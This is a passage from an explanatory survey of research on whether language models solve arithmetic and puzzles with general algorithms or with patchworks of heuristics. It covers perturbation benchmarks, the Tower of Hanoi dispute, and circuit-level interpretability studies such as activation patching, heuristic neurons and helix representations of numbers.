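| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. The second column of results supports this only weakly. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the drops in other models are open to dispute. The significance test treated each model's score on the original problems as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. Critics proposed a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

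The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185, as one would expect from a heuristic that turns every number in the text into an operation. Some of the other remarks are less clearly irrelevant. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donated items should be left out.

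All of those models are now old. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, improved the method by searching for the versions a model is most likely to get wrong, rather than picking them at random as earlier studies had. They collected a model's correct solutions to a template and averaged its internal activity over each one. For a new version, they measured how far the model's activity lay from that of the correct solutions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer had a greater distance than a right one 80% of the time on the GSM-Symbolic templates. The model's uncertainty about its words distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. The search changed one name or number at a time and kept the versions with the greatest distance.

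The searched versions lowered accuracy up to five times as much as random ones did, so a random sample of variants can make a model look more consistent than it is. The search doesn't show how often such failures occur in normal use, because it looks for the worst cases. Not every failure is evidence of a patchwork, either. At medium distances, Mondorf and colleagues mostly saw small arithmetic mistakes, which could be errors in carrying out a sound method. The solutions went badly wrong only at large distances.

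The models tested were Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, which are well behind the frontier of late 2026. There is less evidence about frontier models, though the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports drops in performance on altered versions of competition problems.

### Changed rules

A symbolic variant changes the values in a problem but keeps the method. A changed-rule task alters an assumption that the method normally relies on. Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python in which indexing starts at 1. Their arithmetic task is the easiest to interpret.

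In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. For 37 + 45, the last column gives 7 + 5 = 12, which is one nine and three left over, so the answer is 83. Someone who slipped back into base 10 would say 82. By contrast, 31 + 45 is 76 in both bases, so it can't reveal anything. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 1,000 two-digit sums in each base, and these are the percentages it got right:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
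|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Written steps after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

A model could fail such a task because it misunderstood the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that comes after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the gap.

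GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 may be harder than base 10 because numbers in a smaller base tend to have more digits, but that would make base 8 harder still. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare. An algorithm that takes the base as a setting wouldn't depend on how common the base is, so the ordering of GPT-4's results is better evidence against such an algorithm than the size of any one gap.

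These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 had one addition procedure for all bases. They don't show that its base-10 addition was a patchwork, because column addition hard-coded for base 10 is still an algorithm, though a narrower one. But in the last row, sixteen examples raised base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, so GPT-4 either already had most of the procedure or could learn it quickly. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

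Newer models may write more when a rule is unfamiliar, as well as make more errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that models wrote an average of 7,391 tokens per attempt at multiplication in base 7 and 2,702 for addition in base 10, though this comparison changes the operation as well as the base. The limit was 10,240 tokens, so some of the multiplication attempts were probably cut off, and a tester who looked only at the answers would count those as mistakes in reasoning.

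### Error patterns

Wrong answers often reveal more about a mechanism than accuracy does. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. When the right answer is 833, such a model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 834. If it handled numbers as quantities, like lengths on a ruler, its errors should usually be small.

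A second task supported the same conclusion. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit. If it compared quantities, 121 and 122 should be harder to tell apart than 121 and 221. But its accuracy was 94% when the last digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed.

This is good evidence that the model works digit by digit, but both an algorithm and a heuristic ensemble can work that way. To tell them apart, the tester needs to work out which digit errors each would make. A column adder that sometimes drops a carry gives answers that are too low by 10 or 100, and only on sums that need a carry. If the voting machine lacks a band rule, it still gets the last digit right but leaves the rest of the answer undecided, so the answer could be too high or too low. These errors would cluster on the pairs of bands the missing rule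 would have covered, whether or not the sum needs a carry.

If a one-sentence description of the errors predicts both which inputs fail and what the wrong answers are, it is strong evidence for a single faulty procedure. The tester should check the description on new inputs, since it's easy to find a pattern in a list of old errors.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

If a model already contains a general principle, fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data) with a few examples should be enough for it to apply that principle to a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They call it an "inductive bias probe", but it is based on what a model learns from new examples, not on its internal activity.

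Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the masses of the planet and the sun and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. The program did find Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

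Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics, but two things weaken that conclusion. First, the path of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer could learn to predict paths while mostly ignoring that mass, even though the force depends on it. A model that used Newton's law should still have got the effect of distance right, however, and three of the five formulas don't contain distance at all. Second, a model can predict orbits without Newton's law. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that continued ellipses would be running a general algorithm for orbits without representing forces. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the transformer doesn't use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it predicts orbits with a patchwork of heuristics.

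The general version of the test can be used even where there is no famous law. The tester chooses a description of the state that a model ought to track, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They then invent many small datasets in which the label depends only on that state, and fine-tune the model on each. One score measures how consistently the model makes the same prediction for inputs with the same state, and a second measures how often it makes different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are needed, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would get a perfect score on the first.

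On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.70 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect. One without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the model more inclined to use the board. The trained model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. That is enough to predict legal moves, which was all its training required.

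### A collapse with more than one reading

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret even a dramatic failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made any size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

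Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped abruptly to almost zero on larger ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks (255 moves). Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models fail to use explicit algorithms.

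Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi needs more than 300,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a boat that holds three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the models were still marked wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded.

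In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the collapse came long before the token limit, because the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens and the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen had also noticed this, and suggested that models stop early because they expect a long answer. That could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the start.

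Writing a program and carrying out its steps by hand are different capabilities, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model could also reproduce the standard Tower of Hanoi program from memory, since it appears in many textbooks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the tower at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also avoids output limits, by testing no more than eight disks. On solvable river crossings, Gemini managed 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

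So length alone isn't the obstacle. A boat for four allows a simple loop, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, and Gemini could repeat it for a long time. Random slips don't explain the tower failures either. If slips were random, a model that typically goes wrong around move 40 would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of an error on each move, and would finish the 31 moves of the five-disk tower less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that tower almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

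The remaining possibility is a mechanism that gets worse as the number of disks grows. The published behaviour fits both a model that runs the right algorithm but loses track of where the disks are, and one that mixes remembered solutions to small towers with rough rules for larger ones.

Language models of late 2026 solve research-level problems in mathematics, so these puzzles no longer show the limits of what they can do. But it is still unclear how consistent their abilities are. We can't tell from a model's proof of a difficult theorem whether it will get every version of a routine calculation right.

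### What a pass and a failure license

Passing a test rules out only the mechanisms that would have failed it. If a model adds random 20-digit numbers without error, it isn't relying on stored answers, because there are far too many such sums to store. It might still fail on long chains of carries, which random sums rarely contain. The tester can claim that the capability holds for a stated kind of input, in the setup tested, for that version of the model. The claim is stronger if someone searched hard for failures, as Mondorf and colleagues did, and stronger still if a plausible rival mechanism would have failed the test.

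Before drawing conclusions from a failed test, the tester should check that the problem has a solution, that the answer fits within the output limits and that the model understood the instructions. If so, the failure shows that the mechanism doesn't work reliably on those inputs in that setup, which is enough to act on for someone who needs the model to handle such inputs. The failure doesn't show that the capability is a patchwork, because an algorithm that works only in base 10 or only for numbers of one length also fails outside its scope. A patchwork is more likely if the failures are irregular and depend on how familiar the names, numbers or rules are. When a limited algorithm and a patchwork would produce the same failures, the tester has to look inside the model.

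## Tracing a mechanism inside the model, step by step

In October 2024, Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov released *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a good example of how to look inside a language model. They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They studied Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which Meta had released that year, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are far behind the models of late 2026, so the findings are now of historical interest. But researchers still use the procedure, and anyone with access to a model's weights could repeat it on another capability.

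The models had to answer problems with two numbers, such as "226 - 68 =", in a single pass. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, but the main experiments gave similar results on the other three models.

### Choosing the prompts

The problems used whole numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations, with division rounded down. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems whose answer is a single token, which for the Llama models excludes negative answers and answers above 999. The prompt "226 - 68 =" is then four tokens, and the model computes the whole answer, 158, at the equals sign.

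They also kept only problems that the model answers correctly, because they wanted to explain how it succeeds. How much this leaves out depends on the model. These are the percentages that each one got right:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

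For Llama3-8B the filter removes few problems, but for Pythia it removes 96% of the subtractions. (The two older models look better at division partly because half of the division problems have the answer 0.)

Each prompt also needs a counterfactual prompt, which is another problem with a different answer. For "226 - 68 =" it could be "91 - 37 =", whose answer is 54.

### Patching each component

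The next step is activation patching, from "91 - 37 =" into "226 - 68 =", one component at a time. If a component carries information about the numbers, 158 should become less likely and 54 more likely. This formula combines the two changes:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

Here r is the original answer, r′ is the counterfactual answer, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after patching. Suppose patching one attention head lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the probability of 54 from 0.001 to 0.002. The first fraction is 1, the second is 0.5, and the effect is 0.75.

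Both fractions measure relative change, so a rise in an answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts as a large effect, even though the model would still never give that answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with raw token scores instead of probabilities, and the same components ranked highest.

In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads had a large effect, and three of them mattered for all four operations. At the equals sign, one of the three attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number, so together they bring in 226, the minus sign and 68. By then the first MLP layer has already added some information about each number. For example, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68.

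MLP layers in the second half of the model then turn this information into an answer. Probes supported this, because they could decode the answer accurately only at the equals sign and only after the middle layers had begun to compute it.

### Measuring what the circuit keeps

These heads and the MLP layers form a candidate circuit. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything else at its average activity and calculated the faithfulness:

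faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(full model) − S(nothing))

S is the score of the right answer's token divided by the highest score of any token, averaged over the prompts. It equals 1 if the right answer always has the highest score. S(nothing) is the value of S when every component is fixed at its average. If S is 1 for the full model, 0.98 for the circuit and 0.5 when every component is fixed, the faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96.

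The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, but this doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the problems right. Whenever S is below 1 on a prompt, another token scores higher than the right answer, so the circuit gets that prompt wrong, even if only narrowly. The circuit also kept every MLP layer, and these hold most of the model's weights. The saving was in attention heads. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20.

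High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is the only one, either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a test of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. They found two circuits that both got every case right but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections.

It also doesn't show that the circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found for the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit for addition alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms. A researcher who averages over many arithmetic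 problems could also combine mechanisms without noticing, for instance if the model handled small and large numbers differently.

### Going down to neurons

To find out how the MLP layers produce the answer, Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons and ranked them by the same effect formula. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers (roughly 1.5% of the neurons there, or about 3,200 in total) were enough to keep faithfulness high when the rest were fixed at their averages.

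The four operations share many but not all of these neurons. For each pair of operations, an average of 54% of the neurons in their combined sets belong to both. The rest of the analysis therefore treats each operation separately.

Ranking neurons by their average effect can hide differences between prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made a separate neuron-level circuit for each prompt on six tasks, including addition. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts for that task. A patchwork would produce this result because it would apply different rules to different inputs, but reuse was also low on most of the other tasks, so the result is weak evidence about arithmetic specifically. Two methods of ranking the neurons produced circuits that overlapped by only 16%, so anyone who repeats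 this step should try more than one method.

### Matching neurons to heuristics

By looking at when the important neurons fire, Nikankin and colleagues came up with five types of heuristic:

| Type | Example of a rule | Does "226 - 68 =" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Modulo | The result is divisible by 8 | No |
| Digit pattern | One number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place | No |
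| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | No |
| Several results | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 (division only) | No |

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. Take the neuron that fires when the result is between 150 and 180. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are 45,451 subtractions without a negative answer, and 4,216 of them have a result in that range. The program ranks all the subtractions by how strongly the neuron supports the right answer, which is its activity multiplied by the score that its fixed contribution gives to the right token. It takes the top 4,216 and counts how many have a result in the range. If at least 60% do, the neuron gets the label. (For rules about the two numbers being combined, such as "the first number is even", the program ranks by activity alone.)

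On average, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for an operation matched at least one rule, and many matched several. Inspecting the others by hand revealed no clear patterns.

The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the range from 150 to 180 would score about 9% on that rule by chance, but a neuron unrelated to whether the first number is even would score about 50%, because about half of all subtractions have an even first number. The program also tries hundreds of rules on each neuron, which gives it many chances to find a match. A useful control is to run the same program on neurons that have no effect on arithmetic and count how many get a label.

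### Knocking heuristics out

A label describes only when a neuron fires, so Nikankin and colleagues checked whether the model depends on the heuristics by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, they used 100 problems that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the intact model had answered correctly.

Removing every neuron for a rule lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 points, from 95% to about 66%. Accuracy fell less on the other problems. In the tidy voting machine, losing one band rule would spoil every sum it covers. The heuristics in Llama3-8B overlap much more, and the remaining ones usually provide enough votes. The drop was also modest because the neurons follow their rules imperfectly. For example, a neuron might fire for most problems with an even first number but not for "226 - 68 =".

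The second knockout test started from a single problem. For "226 - 68 =", the researcher listed every rule the problem fits, such as an even first number and a result between 150 and 180, and switched off the neurons that best match those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. Given only a problem's two numbers and its answer, the labels therefore predict which neurons the model needs to solve it.

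This is good evidence that the labels are accurate, but weaker evidence against an algorithm. Neurons whose rules don't apply are mostly inactive, so switching them off was bound to do little harm. Neurons that look like separate heuristics can also come from one short formula, as He and colleagues showed for a small network that does modular addition. A rival account describes addition in some of the same models as a version of the Clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) sorted 28 important neurons in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B by the period of the waves they follow. The knockout tests show that the model depends on many partial rules, but not whether a shorter algorithm generates those rules.

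### Where the wrong answers come from

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average. If the model failed because it lacked a rule for some inputs, we would expect them to have fewer.

They then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the score of the correct token. This total was slightly lower when the model answered incorrectly. The model's errors therefore seem to come more from weak contributions than from missing ones, which makes the errors hard to predict from a list of its heuristics. Such a list would show that "226 - 68 =" matches many heuristics, but not whether their combined effect is strong enough to produce the correct answer.

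The difference was slight and the sample was only 100 problems. The total also measured support only for the correct token, but a model gives a wrong answer when another token scores higher. A fuller test would measure the gap between the correct token's score and the highest score among the other tokens.

### Looking back through training

The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied memorised its answers before it switched to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues checked whether a language model goes through a similar change. They used Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies of it from throughout training. The versions they compared ranged from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

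The heuristics built up gradually during training. At each stage, the heuristic neurons that survived to the end provided on average 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution to accuracy. The others became less important over time. Switching off 25 heuristic neurons per layer, chosen to fit the problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers concluded that a separate algorithmic mechanism was unlikely to have existed at any point they examined.

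This is fairly convincing for Pythia, since a second mechanism should have kept some answers right after the knockout. But Pythia ended training with 30% accuracy on addition and 4% on subtraction, so it is the least likely of the four models to have found an algorithm. Nobody can repeat the test on the Llama models without copies saved during their training. The result is therefore weak evidence about how better models learn arithmetic.

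In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a talk given a year after the study, Belinkov (2025) placed the bag of heuristics between memorisation and generalisation. He suggested that it might help explain language models beyond arithmetic, but also said that interpretability research had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models.

### Choices that could have shaped the result

Several choices in the procedure could have favoured the conclusion. People defined the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and the program could only find the types on their list. It had no label for "part of a larger procedure", so even a neuron that belonged to one would have been labelled a heuristic or left unlabelled. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the problem of human bias and suggest looking for a way to identify the types without it.

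The 60% threshold is a compromise between false matches and missed ones, chosen by judging a sample of matches by hand. A stricter threshold would have left more neurons unexplained, so the 91% figure depends partly on this choice. The knockout results are more robust because they measure what happens to the model's answers.

Because the study keeps only correct answers, it mainly explains how a model succeeds. For Pythia and GPT-J, correct answers are a small and possibly unusual part of their behaviour. The study examines failure directly only when it compares 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

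The restriction to single-token numbers may matter most for newer models. Column addition needs separate digits, and a model that reads 226 as one token has to recover them first. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read numbers digit by digit might give different results, and there is some evidence that such models represent numbers differently. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. They swapped parts of its internal activity between problems to see which parts controlled the answer. Swapping only the parts that rise and fall in regular waves as numbers increase had 23% of the effect of swapping the model's whole representation of the number, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models differ in many other ways, so the tokens may not be the cause, but the neuron types found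 in Llama3-8B may not exist in Gemma.

### The same neurons in words and code

All the problems so far used symbols. A model with one mechanism for subtraction should use the same neurons for "226 - 68 =", for a line of Python that does the same subtraction, and for a story about a shop that has 226 apples and sells 68. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models.

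Patching every neuron separately to find the important ones is slow, so they first estimated all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each neuron would alter the answer. They then patched only the 2,000 neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effects and kept the 200 whose patching had the most effect. They repeated this for each operation in each of the three formats.

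The sets for the three formats overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as Naganna and colleagues added lower-ranked ones, so the less important neurons are more specific to a format. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons working in the later layers, faithfulness on addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout, so these results concern only the last part of the computation.

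Llama-3-8B's accuracy still differs between formats. On the same pool of multiplication problems, it got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

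They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The transfer shows that the same neurons carry the answer in both formats, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. Neurons copied from a successful run already contain the right answer, so they would correct the output even if the fault lay earlier, for instance if the attention heads had brought in the wrong number.

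Naganna and colleagues also ran the neuron-labelling program on the shared neurons in each format. For addition, 54% of the labelled neurons got exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The average over the four operations was 31%. A more lenient measure, the overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, averaged 0.75, but labels can overlap by chance when neurons have many of them. For multiplication, shuffled labels gave an overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the real labels.

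About a quarter of the shared addition neurons and almost half of the shared division neurons got no label. These neurons matter to the answer in every format, but the five types of heuristic don't describe what they do.

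## Deciding between two descriptions that both fit

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, February 2025) came out four months after the study by Nikankin and colleagues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about largely the same models. It argues that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all add with a version of the Clock, the algorithm known from small networks that do modular addition. Both teams intervened on the models and got effects that fitted their own accounts. Either one team claimed more than its evidence supports, or the two teams described the same computation in different words.

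### Numbers on a helix

The Clock works on a dial that wraps round, but ordinary numbers keep growing. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore combined dials with a straight line. A point that moves round a circle and along a line at the same time traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Their version has one line and four circles, which return to their starting points after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. These are the circles' periods. Nine quantities then describe each number a:

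a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For 95, this means its size plus its positions on the circles: 1 on the circle with period 2, 0 on period 5, 5 on period 10, and 95 on period 100. A fitted table of weights turns the nine quantities into a prediction of the model's activity when it reads the number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods mainly from regular repeats in GPT-J's activity. This evidence was fragile, since the period of 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. The case for the helix therefore depends on activation patching. Suppose the model runs on 12 + 45, and a researcher replaces its activity on the 12 with what the helix predicts for 37. If the helix captures what the model needs for the addition, the model's score for the answer 82 (37 + 45) should rise.

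For comparison, they also patched in the model's real activity, and a summary from principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps the directions in which the activity varies most and assumes nothing about circles. The summary had nine quantities, like the helix. These are the rises in the right answer's score in GPT-J, at whichever layer gave the largest effect:

| Task | Real activity | PCA | Helix |
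|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Is a odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activity, compared with 73% for PCA. On the last three tasks it did worse than PCA, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must have some structure that the helix leaves out.

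Two controls suggest that the helix formula, despite its nine quantities, wouldn't fit just anything. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it beat PCA. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no real effect on the answers. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity also did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that position. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses these circles to represent the numbers it adds, though it doesn't show how the model adds them.

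### The step that nobody isolated

In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts, with the rest held at their average activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input to each neuron in that 1% with a fitted combination of waves, and the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

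"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not establish how GPT-J's MLP layers make the helix for the sum. It suggests that the layers may use the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but the Pizza algorithm also starts from two points on a circle and ends with the position of their sum. The experiments support the claim that GPT-J combines circles, but they don't show that it does so in the Clock's way.

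The Clock account is also weaker for Llama, the model that adds best. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The older models did much worse on Nikankin and colleagues' larger numbers and plainer prompts. Patching in the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, and they note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look unlike those in GPT-J. They also accept that the Clock could be one of several methods in the same model, so the papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

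### Rough size and last digit

A third team, at Anthropic, used a different tool on a different model, the small commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how features inside the model influence one another when it adds 36 and 59, and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. The paths then combine to give 95.

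Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 made Claude answer 98. The answer stayed in the nineties, and only the last digit changed, to 8, which is the last digit of 9 + 9. Likewise, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The paths seem to be real, but the details of the account are not exact.

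When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding in columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it computes the answer. But tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tool.

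Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found similar signs in an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, by turning its activity at each layer into a provisional answer. On larger sums, the provisional answer was about the right size by layer 28, but the correct answer became likely only around layers 35 to 40. This fits a rough estimate followed by an exact answer but, as with probes, doesn't show that the model uses the estimate.

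### An adder that also works out months

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" When the model reads the name of a month, its activity places the month on a circle of twelve. This suggests that it answers by moving six steps round the circle, but it could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Both descriptions fit the circle and give the right answer, so the researchers looked for cases where the descriptions make different predictions.

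One such place is the end of the year. On a circle, going from November to February is no harder than going from March to June. But the model got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% right when the sum was higher. Days of the week and hours of the day showed the same pattern:

| | Correct without wrapping round | Correct when wrapping round |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
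| Days of the week | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

The other test was to patch activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The patched model gave different numbers for month questions with sums of 3 and 15. If the model had moved round a circle of twelve, those sums would have looked the same, because both lead to March. The patched model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and the patch never made it name a month.

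This also showed where the errors arise. The model often fails on questions like "What month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30. In 63% of the patches from questions it had answered wrongly, the sum was still correct, so those failures came from converting the sum back to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does that conversion.

The addition itself takes place mainly in layer 18, and mostly in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, each neuron's output has its own direction on that group's circle, and the combined output points to the position of the sum.

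*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this as several small additions that run in parallel. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 2 adds 0 and 0 to get 0. The circle with period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4. The circle with period 10 adds 6 and 8, passes zero, and also gets 4. Combined with the longer circles, which show the approximate size, these results identify 14.

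To check that the circles affect the answer, the researchers moved the model's activity to a different position on them, and the answer changed as predicted. But they had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, so Goodfire calls the account incomplete. An intervention that strong shows that later layers can respond to the circles, but the ablation results are better evidence that the model relies on them in normal use.

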